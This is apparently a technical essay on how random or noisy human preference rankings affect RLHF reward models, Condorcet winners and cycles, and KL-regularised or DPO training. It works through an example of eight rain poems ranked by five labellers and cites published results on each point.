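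If a different person judges each of the 28 pairs of rain poems, the votes are 28 independent coin flips under impartial culture, and about 12 percent of the possible outcomes have no finite fit. If five labellers each rank all the poems instead, there is no finite fit only when all five put the same poem, or the same larger group of poems, at the top or bottom. This happens in about one in 2,000 panels.

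Xiao and colleagues take a more favourable view of single labels. They assume that exactly one labeller judges each pair, and they allow the votes to form cycles. They prove that if one response wins all its contests, the fit puts it first, and that if the votes are consistent with a single ranking, the fit returns that ranking. They offer this to explain why RLHF works well in practice even though the Borda rule can pass over a response that beats every other. In both cases the unpenalised rewards are infinite, so the result is best read as a statement about the order of the rewards under a small penalty. The "majority" on each pair is also just one person's vote, so when rankings are random, the fit recovers an order that the next labeller wouldn't share.

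### Majority-vote labels

When several people judge each pair, a developer can replace their votes with one label for the majority's choice before fitting. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent developers do this. Xiao and colleagues recommend it, and they prove that each response's reward then depends on how many rivals it beats by a majority, so the fit follows the Copeland rule instead of the Borda rule. The proof is the same as before, except that every win rate is rounded to 0 or 1.

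An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrates the case for this relabelling. Sixty percent of people prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer A to C, and 90 percent prefer B to C. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the higher Borda score, 1.3 wins per person against A's 1.2, because it beats C by a much wider margin. An ordinary fit therefore puts B first. After relabelling, A has two majority wins and B has one, so A comes first. Xiao and colleagues prove that relabelling always puts a response first if a majority prefers it to each of the others. Relabelling also always gives one response a higher reward than another if all labellers prefer it.

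These guarantees concern the majorities among the labellers who were asked. When those majorities are due to chance, relabelling makes the noise much worse. It turns a three-to-two split, which an ordinary fit counts as a 60 percent win rate, into a 100 percent win rate, the same as a unanimous vote.

In the panel above, A and D each win six majority contests, C and H win four, B and F win three, and E and G win one. Fitting the reward model to these 28 labels gives rewards of 2.07 for A and D, 0.37 for C and H, −0.37 for B and F, and −2.07 for E and G. The predicted chance that someone prefers D to G rises from 85 to 98 percent, although nobody's ranking has changed and the population is still evenly split.

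We can estimate the effect for random panels in general. Each poem has seven majority contests, and the outcome of each has a variance of 1/4. Two contests that involve the same poem are correlated, as individual votes are, and with five labellers the correlation between the majorities is 0.24. The number of majority wins therefore has a variance of

(7 + 42 × 0.24)/4 ≈ 4.3,

where 42 is the number of ordered pairs among the seven contests. There is now one label per pair, so the approximate reward is half the number of majority wins above 3.5. Its standard deviation is about 1.03, twice the 0.51 of the ordinary fit. The straight-line approximation is poor for gaps this large, and exact rewards are larger still. A poem that wins all seven contests has an infinite reward unless there is a penalty.

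The difference grows with the size of the panel. In an ordinary fit, 1,001 labellers would bring the standard deviation down to 0.04, since nearly every win rate would be close to one half. With majority labels it would still be about 1.0, because relabelling keeps the winner of each comparison but discards the narrow margin. Asking more people about the rain poems would therefore not make the reward model any less confident.

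Majority labels also conflict with another aim in the same paper. Xiao and colleagues argue that if three of five people prefer one response and two prefer the other, a language model that always produces the first ignores the minority, and that a fairer model would produce the first 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent. The ordinary fit preserves this split when there are only two responses, but majority labels discard it before the fit begins.

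A developer could keep the benefit and avoid some of the harm by relabelling only pairs with a clear majority. But with five labellers, about ten of the 28 pairs would have one by chance, so a lot of noise would remain. Which kind of label to choose depends on whether the population has majorities to recover, and the panel's majorities aren't enough to determine that.

### Reward models on pairs that divide people

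Each rain poem has its own reward, fitted to votes on those same poems. Real reward models score responses that no labeller has seen, and they might in principle learn to give similar rewards to responses that tend to divide people. *Diverging Preferences* tested this in experiments run in 2024 and published at a machine learning conference in July 2025.

The researchers trained reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3. They used MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which both include individual judgements from several labellers per pair of responses. For each dataset, they trained one Bradley-Terry model on majority-vote labels and another on all the individual labels. They then measured how strongly each model favoured one response over the other on pairs left out of training.

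They sorted these pairs by how much the labellers agreed. In the first group, no labeller rejected the majority's choice. In the second, most labellers called the pair a tie. In the third, the labellers diverged, and on some of these pairs, some labellers significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that each model assigned to the response it scored higher.

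| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers agree on a winner | 78.6 | 66.9 | 75.1 | 71.8 |
| Most labellers call it a tie | 66.3 | 58.0 | 67.3 | 63.1 |
| Labellers diverge | 79.8 | 66.3 | 72.2 | 67.8 |
| Significant preferences both ways | 82.0 | 69.0 | 73.1 | 69.4 |
| All test pairs | 76.2 | 64.7 | 72.5 | 68.8 |

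On MultiPref, the models were about as confident when people disagreed as when they agreed. They were most confident on the pairs with significant preferences in both directions. There were only 74 such pairs and 127 with agreement, so the differences of two or three points mean little. But a model that had learned to recognise disagreement should have been much less confident on the divided pairs, and these models were not. On HelpSteer2, confidence fell by three or four points on divided pairs.

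Training on all the labels made the models less confident overall, as the calculation for the rain poems would suggest. Confidence did not fall much more on divisive pairs than on others. On MultiPref, average confidence fell by 11.7 points where labellers agreed and by 13.5 points where they diverged. The models were, however, less confident on pairs that most labellers called ties.

The researchers also tested whether the reward gap could identify response pairs that strongly divided labellers, treating a small gap as a sign of division. They measured the chance that this method ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen pair of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5. The MultiPref models scored 0.46 with majority labels and 0.44 with all labels, slightly worse than guessing. Two larger reward models trained by other groups scored 0.49 and 0.40. Models that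 predict a spread of scores for each response did better.

The problem also appeared when a language model judged MultiPref pairs. Although it could declare a tie, it named a winner on 73.1 percent of the pairs where people agreed and 73.8 percent of those where they diverged.

None of these pairs comes from a prompt whose rankings are known to be random, and four labellers who disagree may belong to a population with a clear majority. The models' confidence comes from cues learned on thousands of other prompts, rather than from noise as in the rain example. In both cases, the model gives each response a single reward, so it can express an even split only as a reward gap of zero. A developer who sees a gap of 1.5 can't tell whether it comes from broad agreement, chance agreement on the panel, or a cue that labellers liked on other prompts.

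## Looking for a majority winner: Condorcet winners and cycles

The five labellers in the worked panel have no Condorcet winner. D beats six of the other seven poems by a majority but loses to H by three votes to two. A also beats six and loses only to D. Since A beats H, these three poems form a cycle, and a longer cycle includes all eight: D over A, A over B, B over E, E over G, G over F, F over C, C over H, and H over D. Each labeller's ranking is consistent, and every pair is tied in the population, so the cycle exists only in the pooled votes of these five people.

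Most random panels of this size have a majority winner. How often one exists depends on the number of labellers, the number of responses, and which labellers judge which pairs.

### The smallest case

Three labellers can rank three responses in 216 equally likely ways. Guilbaud counted 12 of these, or 5.6 percent, that produce a majority cycle, and the other 94.4 percent have a Condorcet winner. To derive the count, suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Each majority needs at least two votes, so the cycle needs at least six. A consistent labeller can supply at most two, because anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. All three labellers must therefore supply exactly two, and each must disagree with a different majority. Their rankings must then be ABC, BCA and CAB, which can be assigned to the three labellers in six ways. The cycle in the opposite direction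 accounts for the other six sets of rankings.

With three responses and an odd number of labellers, there is no Condorcet winner exactly when the majority preferences form a cycle. With four or more responses, a cycle can also form among the responses that lose to the winner, so cycles are more common than missing winners.

### Adding labellers

A larger panel is slightly less likely to have a winner. For three responses, the chance is 94.4 percent with three labellers and 93.1 percent with five, and it approaches 91.2 percent as the panel grows. Kim and Shin (2026), in *Kelly's Conjectures on Condorcet Winner Probabilities for Odd Electorates*, prove that adding two labellers to an odd panel always lowers the chance of a winner if there are at least three responses. Adding a response also lowers it if the panel is odd and has at least three labellers. Jerry Kelly conjectured both results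 in 1974. For eight responses, Kim and Shin's exact formula gives 72.9 percent with three labellers and 66.6 percent with five.

A single labeller always has a favourite, which beats every other poem. With more labellers, a poem's majority results against different rivals are less correlated, which makes it less likely that one poem wins all its contests. The correlation between a poem's results against two rivals is 0.33 with one labeller, 0.26 with three, 0.24 with five and 0.22 with a very large panel.

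About two in three random panels of five would therefore find a poem that beats all seven others, even though no poem has any advantage in the population. A developer could easily mistake this for a clear verdict, but if five new people ranked the same poems, that poem would be the Condorcet winner only one time in twelve.

Panels with an even number of labellers are less likely to have a Condorcet winner than odd panels of similar size, because a response that ties with another can't win. Two labellers have a Condorcet winner only if they share a favourite, which happens one time in eight for the rain poems. With three responses, the chance of a winner is 94.4 percent for three labellers, 44.4 percent for four and 93.1 percent for five. The gap between odd and even panels closes slowly as panels grow. Caizergues and colleagues show that, for m labellers, the chance differs from its limit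 by a correction proportional to 1/√m, whose size depends on whether m is odd or even. For odd panels ranking three responses, this correction is zero. A panel of 101 has a winner 91.3 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for a panel of 100.

The limit for very large panels follows from the correlations between votes. Divide each of A's margins by √m. With many labellers, the results behave like normally distributed variables, and any two of them have a correlation of 1/3. We can build such variables from a shared part, which represents A's general standing with the panel, and a separate part for each rival. Once the shared part is fixed, A's contests are independent, so the chance of winning them all is a simple power. Averaging over the shared part and multiplying by n, because any response could be the winner, gives

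n ∫ Φ(y)^(n−1) · e^(−y²)/√π dy,

where Φ(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below y. Pittel (2025), in *On Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner*, arrives at the same integral. Integration by parts turns it into a form that is easier to use:

chance of a winner = (2√π/(n + 1)) × (average maximum of n + 1 standard normal draws).

The average maximum of nine draws is 1.485, so the limit for eight poems is 58.5 percent. For four responses it is 82.5 percent.

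Pittel studied what happens when the numbers of labellers and responses both grow. He proves that the chance of a Condorcet winner tends to zero if the number of labellers grows much faster than the fourth power of the number of responses, and he asks whether a weaker condition would be enough. Even for eight poems the fourth power is 4,096, so his theorem applies to groups the size of an electorate rather than a labelling panel.

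Liu and colleagues ran a simulation with three responses and found cycles about 6 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for uniformly random rankings in a large panel. Their figure is lower because the simulation drew at random the share of people who hold each of the six possible rankings, with every combination of shares equally likely. Most populations drawn this way are lopsided, with 41 percent of people on average holding the most popular ranking, and this often creates a clear winner. Under impartial culture, exactly one sixth of the population holds each ranking, and a large sample stays close to that even split.

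### Adding responses

Garman and Kamien in 1968 and DeMeyer and Plott in 1970 calculated the chance of a Condorcet winner for small numbers of voters and options. They conjectured that it falls to zero as options are added while the number of voters stays fixed. Robert May proved this in 1971 and worked out how fast the chance falls for three voters. The rate for larger panels remained unknown until Sauermann found it in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022).

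Her proof replaces rankings with scores. Each labeller gives every response an independent random number between 0 and 1, then ranks the responses from lowest number to highest. This makes all orderings equally likely, so it is another way to generate impartial culture.

Now fix the scores that the labellers gave to one response, A. If a labeller's score for A is 0.2, then a rival's score is lower with probability 0.2, so that labeller prefers the rival to A with probability 0.2. Labellers score independently, so we can calculate the chance Q that a rival wins a majority against A. For three labellers with scores x, y and z it is

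Q = xy + xz + yz − 2xyz.

A's contests with its n − 1 rivals depend on each other because they all involve A. Once A's scores are fixed, the contests are independent, since the rivals' scores are also independent of each other. The chance that A beats every rival is then (1 − Q)^(n−1). Averaging this chance over A's scores and multiplying by n gives the exact chance that a winner exists.

Suppose all five labellers give A a score of 0.2, which places it around the top fifth of everything they might read. Each rival then has a 5.8 percent chance of beating A. A is the Condorcet winner 66 percent of the time against seven rivals, but only 0.3 percent of the time against 99.

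The same reasoning gives the rate. With m = 2k − 1 labellers, a rival needs k votes to beat A. If all of A's scores are about x, and x is small, the probability that a rival gets those votes is proportional to x^k. A has a reasonable chance of beating all n − 1 rivals only if x^k is at most about 1/n, so x is at most about n^(−1/k). The probability that all 2k − 1 scores are that low is about n^(−(2k−1)/k). Any of the n responses could be the Condorcet winner, so we multiply by n, and the probability that one exists is about n^(−(k−1)/k).

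Sauermann proves that the chance of a winner is

C_k · n^(−(k−1)/k),

plus an error that shrinks faster, roughly like 1/n. The constant C_k depends only on the number of labellers, and for three labellers it is π^(3/2)/2, or about 2.78. The formula then gives 27.8 percent for 100 responses and 8.8 percent for 1,000, while the exact figures are 25.8 and 8.6 percent. It is much less accurate for short lists. For eight responses it gives 98 percent, when the true chance is 72.9 percent.

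| Responses | Chance of a winner, three labellers | Chance of a winner, very large panel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| 4 | 88.9% | 82.5% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 58.5% |
| 100 | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 8.6% | 1.1% |

By Kim and Shin's theorem, every larger odd panel falls between the two columns. The chance of a winner also falls faster with larger panels as responses are added. Once there are many responses, multiplying their number by ten divides this chance by about 3.2 with three labellers and by about 4.6 with five.

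*Winning in the Limit* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists RLHF among the applications with few voters and many more options. A language model can write a thousand poems about rain, but labellers don't rank that many. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a random panel usually has a winner for lists of that length. The results for large n are best read as describing the majorities a panel would have if its members could rank everything the model might write.

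Lin and colleagues also show that even if the majority requirement is relaxed, so that a response needs only two labellers' support against each rival, the chance that any response qualifies approaches zero as the number of responses grows. This holds for any fixed number of labellers. The scoring argument suggests that the chance falls slowly, though. With five labellers it shrinks only like n^(−1/4), where n is the number of responses, so dividing it by ten takes ten thousand times as many responses.

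A small set of responses does much better than a single response. Lin and colleagues count a labeller as supporting the set against an outsider if the labeller prefers at least one member of the set to it. They prove that, with a large panel and a much larger number of responses, some set of k responses can keep the support of almost 1 − 1/k of the labellers against every outsider, which is almost three quarters for four responses. To build the set, they divide the labellers into k groups and pick a response for each group that all its members rank very high. An outsider may win over one whole group, or parts of several, but it is very unlikely to win over more labellers than one group contains.

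### Cycles become almost certain

Liu and colleagues prove that, for any panel of three or more labellers, the chance of having no cycle shrinks exponentially as responses are added. For odd panels, a short argument gives the same kind of result. If the responses are split into separate groups of three, each group has its own independent chance of forming a cycle, because under impartial culture a labeller's ranking of one group is independent of their ranking of the others. With five labellers, that chance is 6.9 percent. Among 100 responses there are 33 separate groups, so the chance that none of them is cyclic is 0.931³³, or about 9 percent. The true chance of avoiding a cycle is even lower, because triples that cut across groups can also be cyclic.

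Checking triples is enough to detect any cycle, because when there are no ties, every longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle themselves. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same argument reduces longer cycles step by step to a cycle of three. Five random rankings of the rain poems produce an average of 3.9 cyclic triples out of 56, and the worked panel has eight.

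Even without a Condorcet winner, majority preferences can sometimes narrow the field. Social choice theorists use the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. In the worked panel, the Smith set contains all eight poems, so it rules none of them out.

This is typical of long lists. In *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture*, Berchenko and Liu (2026) prove that, for an odd panel of fixed size, the probability that the Smith set contains every response approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. When it does contain every response, a single majority cycle runs through all of them. The chance that the Smith set leaves out a response shrinks at the same rate as the chance of a winner. This can happen when one response beats all the others or when one loses to all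 the others. The two are equally likely, since reversing every ranking turns winners into losers. With three labellers and 1,000 responses, each of these outcomes has an 8.6 percent chance, and in more than 80 percent of panels one cycle goes through all 1,000 responses.

Small Smith sets with several members are much rarer than single winners. Berchenko and Liu prove that the chance of a Smith set with exactly s ≥ 3 members shrinks like n^(−s(k−1)/k). With three labellers, the chance of a Smith set of three responses is proportional to n^(−1.5), compared with n^(−0.5) for a single winner. When labellers rank a long list at random, majority preferences will therefore occasionally yield one winning response, but hardly ever a shortlist.

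### Five labellers or 140

All these figures assume that each labeller ranks every response. If a different person judges each pair, the 28 results for the rain poems are independent coin tosses. A given poem then wins all its contests with a probability of 1/2^(n−1), and the chance that some poem does so is

n/2^(n−1).

This probability is 75 percent for three responses, 50 percent for four, 6.25 percent for eight, and about one in 26,000 for twenty.

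If five labellers each rank eight poems, they provide 140 pairwise judgements, and their rankings produce a majority winner 66.6 percent of the time. A developer could also get 140 judgements from 140 people, with five different people judging each pair. Each majority would then be an independent coin toss, and the chance of a winner would be 6.25 percent. Both designs draw on the same population and collect five votes on each pair, but winners are more common in the first because each labeller's judgements form a consistent ranking.

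Having different people judge each pair affects cycles just as strongly. One triple in four is then cyclic, which makes 14 of the 56 triples on average, instead of 3.9 when the same people judge every pair. The chance of no cycle is one in 6,660, the same as the chance that 28 coin tosses, one for each pair, fit a single ranking.

In 1973, Blin calculated how often cycles occur by treating each pair as an independent fifty-fifty event. Liu and colleagues consider this unrealistic because it allows individuals to have preferences that fit no ranking. But the assumption is accurate for a dataset in which each labeller judges at most one pair of responses per prompt, even if every labeller has a consistent ranking in mind. Many preference datasets are close to this, so a developer who finds many cycles should check which labellers judged which pairs before drawing conclusions about people's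 tastes.

### Whether impartial culture is the worst case

Social choice theorists have often treated impartial culture as the population least likely to produce a winner. William Gehrlein, who wrote a book on Condorcet's paradox, argued in 2002 that cycles should be most common when preferences are closest to evenly split on every pair. This is plausible because an even split gives no response an advantage.

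Sauermann disproves it with a population in which people agree about almost everything. Everyone ranks the eight poems in the same circular order, A to H and back to A, but people start at different points, and each of the eight starting points is equally common. One person's ranking is ABCDEFGH, another's is BCDEFGHA, and so on. Only people who start at B prefer B to A, so A beats B by seven to one. B beats C by the same margin, and the pattern continues round to H, which beats A.

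A poem can be the Condorcet winner in a sample only if it beats the poem just before it in the circle, and only labellers who start with a poem rank it above that neighbour. A winner therefore exists only if a majority of the panel start with the same poem. Five labellers produce a winner 12.8 percent of the time, compared with 66.6 percent when rankings are uniformly random. Sauermann proves that no other population has a lower chance of producing a winner, for any odd number of labellers and any number of responses, provided that each labeller independently ranks all the responses. When a different person judges each pair, uniformly random rankings produce a winner even less often than this worst case.

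This is compatible with the worst-case result of Tsetlin and colleagues, which excludes populations whose own majorities form a cycle, such as Sauermann's. Their conjecture for longer lists also excludes these populations, so her example doesn't refute it.

The worst-case limit of 91.2 percent applies only when the population is exactly tied on every pair of responses, so it's a poor guide to what large panels will do in general. If 55 percent of the population prefer response A to each of two others, a panel of 1,001 labellers will make A the Condorcet winner more than 99 percent of the time. If the population's majorities form a cycle instead, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as the panel grows.

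### A clear favourite can lose too

Small panels are less sensitive to shared preferences, particularly when there are many responses. Liu and colleagues study this with the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. A labeller chooses a top response with probability proportional to its weight, then chooses the next from the remaining responses in the same way, until all are ranked. Equal weights make all rankings equally likely. Liu and colleagues prove that if every weight stays between two fixed positive limits, the chance of a winner still falls towards zero at Sauermann's rate, apart from logarithmic factors, and cycles still become almost certain.

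Suppose one poem has a weight of 10 and all the others have a weight of 1. The population prefers it to any given rival 91 percent of the time. With three labellers and seven rivals, it is the Condorcet winner at least 84 percent of the time. With 999 rivals instead of seven, the chance is at most 8.6 percent. It still beats 976 of them on average, but a Condorcet winner must beat all 999.

The lack of a Condorcet winner is therefore weak evidence that people lack shared preferences. With three labellers and 1,000 responses, there will usually be no Condorcet winner, whether the labellers' tastes are unrelated or nine people in ten love the same poem. The number of contests that the best response wins is much more informative.

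### Whether a cycle means that rewards fail

Liu and colleagues say that a reward model captures a set of preferences if, whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher reward. This is a weak requirement, since the rewards don't need to fit any particular formula or reproduce the size of any majority. They prove that when no pair is tied, such rewards exist if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. If majorities prefer D to A, A to H and H to D, then D's reward would have to be higher than itself. Without a cycle, the majorities put the responses in order, and any rewards that follow that order meet the requirement. Because cycles are almost certain when there are many responses, Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences, and they recommend methods that model pairwise preferences directly.

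This conclusion makes sense if the labellers are the people whose preferences matter. Berchenko and Liu, for example, describe a fixed panel of experts who compare a very large pool of responses. If a hospital asked five senior doctors to set the standard for a medical assistant, their majority preferences would be the ones to represent. A cycle in those preferences would be real, and any reward model would have to contradict at least one of the doctors' majority decisions.

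Even then, a cycle doesn't show how many majorities a reward model must contradict. In the worked panel, the Bradley-Terry rewards contradict six of the 28 majorities, each decided by three votes to two. Ranking the poems in labeller 1's order would contradict only three, the fewest possible, so a reward model can match at most 25. Liu and colleagues leave open how large this shortfall is in general. They also acknowledge that their results often concern many responses, whereas real labellers usually rank only a few.

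The conclusion is much weaker if the labellers are a sample and the developer wants to serve the population they came from. Under impartial culture, every pair of responses is tied in the population, so no reward model can contradict a majority, and a constant reward fits perfectly. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that no pair is tied. Liu and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that it always holds when the number of labellers is odd. That is true of the sample, but an odd number of labellers does not break ties in the population.

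If we drop the assumption and apply their definition to the tied population, every reward model passes because there are no majorities to match. The definition therefore can't distinguish the constant reward, which is exactly right, from the worked panel's rewards, which predict that 85 percent of people prefer D to G.

In the Luce model, the chance that a labeller prefers A to B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of each weight as the reward, so a reward model can represent the population perfectly. Yet Liu and colleagues prove that a sample from this population will almost certainly contain a cycle if there are enough responses. A cycle in the sample therefore doesn't show that rewards fail to represent the population.

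A cycle can also exist in the population itself. In Sauermann's circular population, A beats B by seven to one, B beats C by seven to one, and so on until H beats A, and no reward model can represent all eight majorities. New labellers would reveal whether a cycle exists in the population or arose by chance in one panel. Five people drawn from Sauermann's population would reproduce all eight links 87 percent of the time. Under impartial culture, five new people would reproduce any given link of the worked panel's cycle half the time, and the cycle between D, A and H would reappear in 3.5 percent of new panels.

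If a model will serve people outside the panel, a developer who finds a cycle among five labellers should first consider sampling as the explanation. The cycle shows that the panel's majorities are inconsistent, an inconsistency that random rankings easily produce. To attribute it to the reward model, the developer would need to show that the same cycle persists when more people rank the same responses.

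## Training a language model on the result

The worked panel's reward model scores poem D at 0.85 and poem G at −0.86, although the population is evenly split between them. Developers now train the policy to increase its reward. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the policy can write only the eight rain poems, and the reference model writes each with probability 1/8.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

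Training looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. The solution is well known, and GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build their analysis on it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which then becomes β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

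If every poem has the same reward, exp(r/β) is a common factor and cancels, so the best policy is the reference model for any β above zero. GX-Chen and colleagues regard this as a drawback in mathematics, where training with equal rewards never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. For the rain prompt, a developer should want this result, since the population's rankings give no reason to change the model.

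Training on noisy rewards changes the model. For two poems that the reference model writes equally often, the ratio of their new probabilities is exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward. When five labellers rank eight poems at random, the gap between the two highest rewards averages about 0.31. With β = 0.1, the top poem becomes 23 times as likely as the second and gets about 95 percent of the probability.

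The gap between D and A is smaller in the worked panel, at about 0.12. The table gives the top poem's share in both cases.

| β | Worked panel | Panel with average gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 95% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At β = 0.1, A gets most of the remaining probability in the worked panel and H gets about 2 percent. The result is very sensitive to small changes in the votes. Labeller 1 ranked D first and A second. If this labeller had reversed them, A would have 25 wins and D 24, their rewards would swap, and the model would write A three quarters of the time.

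A β of 0.1 is not extreme, since GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as commonly used. With β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Adding labellers reduces the noise in the rewards. With 1,001 labellers and β = 0.1, the top poem would typically have a probability of about 21 percent, not far above its initial 12.5 percent.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, a policy trained with the KL penalty does too, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. This is true only in the narrow sense that no response's probability reaches zero. In the worked panel at β = 0.1, G has a probability of about one in 35 million.

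Real reference models are far from uniform, which can hide the noise or amplify it. If the reference model writes A twenty times as often as D, D needs a reward lead of β × ln 20, or 0.30, for the trained model to write both equally often. In a typical panel, chance alone produces a lead of about that size between the top two poems.

### The same average rank, with less variety

None of this makes the model better or worse on average for people outside the panel. A new labeller is equally likely to rank any poem, including D, in any of the eight places, so every poem's expected rank is 4.5. A policy's expected rank is a weighted average of these, so it is also 4.5. If we compare two policies by drawing a poem from each, and count identical poems as half a win, each policy wins half the time.

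The five labellers rank D third on average, so a model that writes only for them has improved, but the gain disappears when it writes for anyone else.

The trained model gives readers less variety. If a reader asks for three poems and keeps their favourite, the one they keep has an average rank of about 2.5 under the uniform reference model. Under the policy that writes one poem 95 percent of the time, the average is about 4.3, because the three poems are usually identical. Results also differ more between readers. If the model always writes D, one reader in eight gets their favourite on every request and another one in eight always gets their least favourite, whereas under the reference model every reader gets their favourite one time in eight on average.

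People could enjoy one policy's responses more than another's even if both have the same average rank, but training on the rankings can't favour the more enjoyable policy because the rankings don't show that difference.

### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for training that makes a model virtually disregard minority preferences. In the paper's opening example, 51 percent of labellers prefer one response and 49 percent prefer the other. Even if the reward model captures this split perfectly, maximising reward without a penalty makes the language model produce the first response every time.

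With a penalty of strength β and a uniform reference model, the policy's odds are the labellers' odds raised to the power 1/β. A 51–49 split becomes about 60–40 at β = 0.1 and 98–2 at β = 0.01. When five labellers judge two poems, the closest possible split is three to two, which becomes 98–2 at β = 0.1. Under impartial culture, a panel of five therefore always has a large enough majority to collapse the policy at β = 0.1.

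Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the problem to the reference model. At β = 1 with a uniform reference, the policy reproduces the reward model's preferences exactly, but real reference models are far from uniform. When they drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the model usually assigned one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is part of the reason, since a response's probability shrinks with every word.

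*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty "merely opposes". The rain example fits this explanation better, because its policy collapses even though the reference model is perfectly balanced. Both papers, however, take the rewards as given. In the rain example the rewards differ only through sampling error, so there is no real majority to favour or minority to neglect.

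One remedy for collapse doesn't remove this error. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that a response's probability is proportional to exp(r). Without a reference model to keep its output close to natural language, one small model trained this way wrote nonsense, so they apply the new term only to responses to which the reference model gives a high enough probability. On the researchers' own measure, this version brought the policies of two models 29 and 41 percent closer to their reward models' preferences than standard RLHF did. For the worked panel, a model that followed the exp(r) rule would write D 25 percent of the time and G 4 percent. D's share is much lower than 76 percent, but the model still reproduces a difference that the population doesn't have.

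GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards so that all responses above a chosen threshold become equally likely. With a threshold of zero, a model trained on the rankings from the panel in the worked example would mainly write poems D, A, H and C, about equally often. Another panel would have selected a different group of poems.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO, which needs no separate reward model, works with a margin in reward. For a pair with a chosen response w and a rejected response l, the margin is

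d = β × [ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − ln(π(l)/π_ref(l))].

The quantity d measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the preferred response w and away from the rejected response l. The loss is −ln σ(d), the same as for a Bradley-Terry reward model with a reward gap of d.

The average loss on an evenly split pair is therefore smallest at d = 0, as in the population result. If d is zero for every pair, all eight poems have kept their relative probabilities, so the policy is still the reference model.

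The problem with single labels also arises here, because no finite margin minimises the loss. If only one labeller compares D with G and prefers D, training a policy flexible enough to fit this label perfectly would push G's probability towards zero, whatever the value of β.

In reward-based training, a developer can guard against this by stopping the reward model's training early or penalising large rewards, so that the KL penalty acts on finite rewards. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that DPO loses this source of regularisation by removing the reward model, and so may end up with deterministic answers. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) adds that labels are usually deterministic in practice.

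Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which was designed to avoid the problem, replaces rewards with win rates. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives its objective as the policy's average win rate against a fixed set of rival responses, minus a KL penalty. Under impartial culture, every population win rate is one half, so only the penalty depends on the policy, and the optimum is again the reference model.

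With a finite sample of labels, IPO limits how far one label can move the policy. Its loss is smallest when ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) exceeds ln(π(l)/π_ref(l)) by 1/(2β), which is 5 when β = 0.1. The table shows the results both methods would give for two poems if they fitted the votes exactly, using a uniform reference model and β = 0.1.

| Votes on the pair | Preferred poem under DPO | Preferred poem under IPO |
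|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | 50% |
| 3 to 2 | 98% | 73% |
| 4 to 1 | over 99.99% | 95% |
| A single label | 100% | 99.3% |

IPO is much less sensitive to a narrow majority, but a single random label still moves almost all the probability at this β.

Large language models rarely reach these optima. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) tracked models of three sizes through DPO training on a public dataset of human preferences. The loss fell steadily, but training rarely changed which response in a pair the model gave the higher probability. The models ranked substantially more pairs correctly only long after they had begun to overfit. DPO on the rain prompt would therefore probably stop well short of complete collapse, because training ends early and the model shares its parameters across prompts.

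### Experiments with noisy labels

Researchers usually study noise in DPO by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some pairs. A fair coin toss reverses a label half the time, so flipping 30 percent of labels is like replacing 60 percent of them with coin tosses.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared a model trained with ordinary DPO on partly flipped labels with one trained on the original labels. The first model won 45.9 percent of comparisons when 10 percent of labels were flipped and 34.5 percent when 30 percent were. The paper's method, which reweights pairs using the policy's margins, won between 53 and 55 percent at every noise level tested.

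In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) ran a test closer to random rankings. They replaced up to 30 percent of the pairs in a training set with pairs whose two responses had equal scores, so the label carried no information about which was better. Their method uses the policy's current margin to decide whether to reinforce a label, reverse it or discourage any strong preference. It beat ordinary DPO 58.3 percent of the time without the added ties and 68.5 percent with 30 percent ties. These win rates show that the ties harmed DPO more than they harmed the new method, but they do not measure how much quality DPO lost.

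The experiments measure performance over many prompts, most of which presumably have better and worse answers. On those prompts, false labels contradict preferences that people share. The results don't mean that noise on the rain prompt makes the rain poems worse, since no policy can change their average rank.

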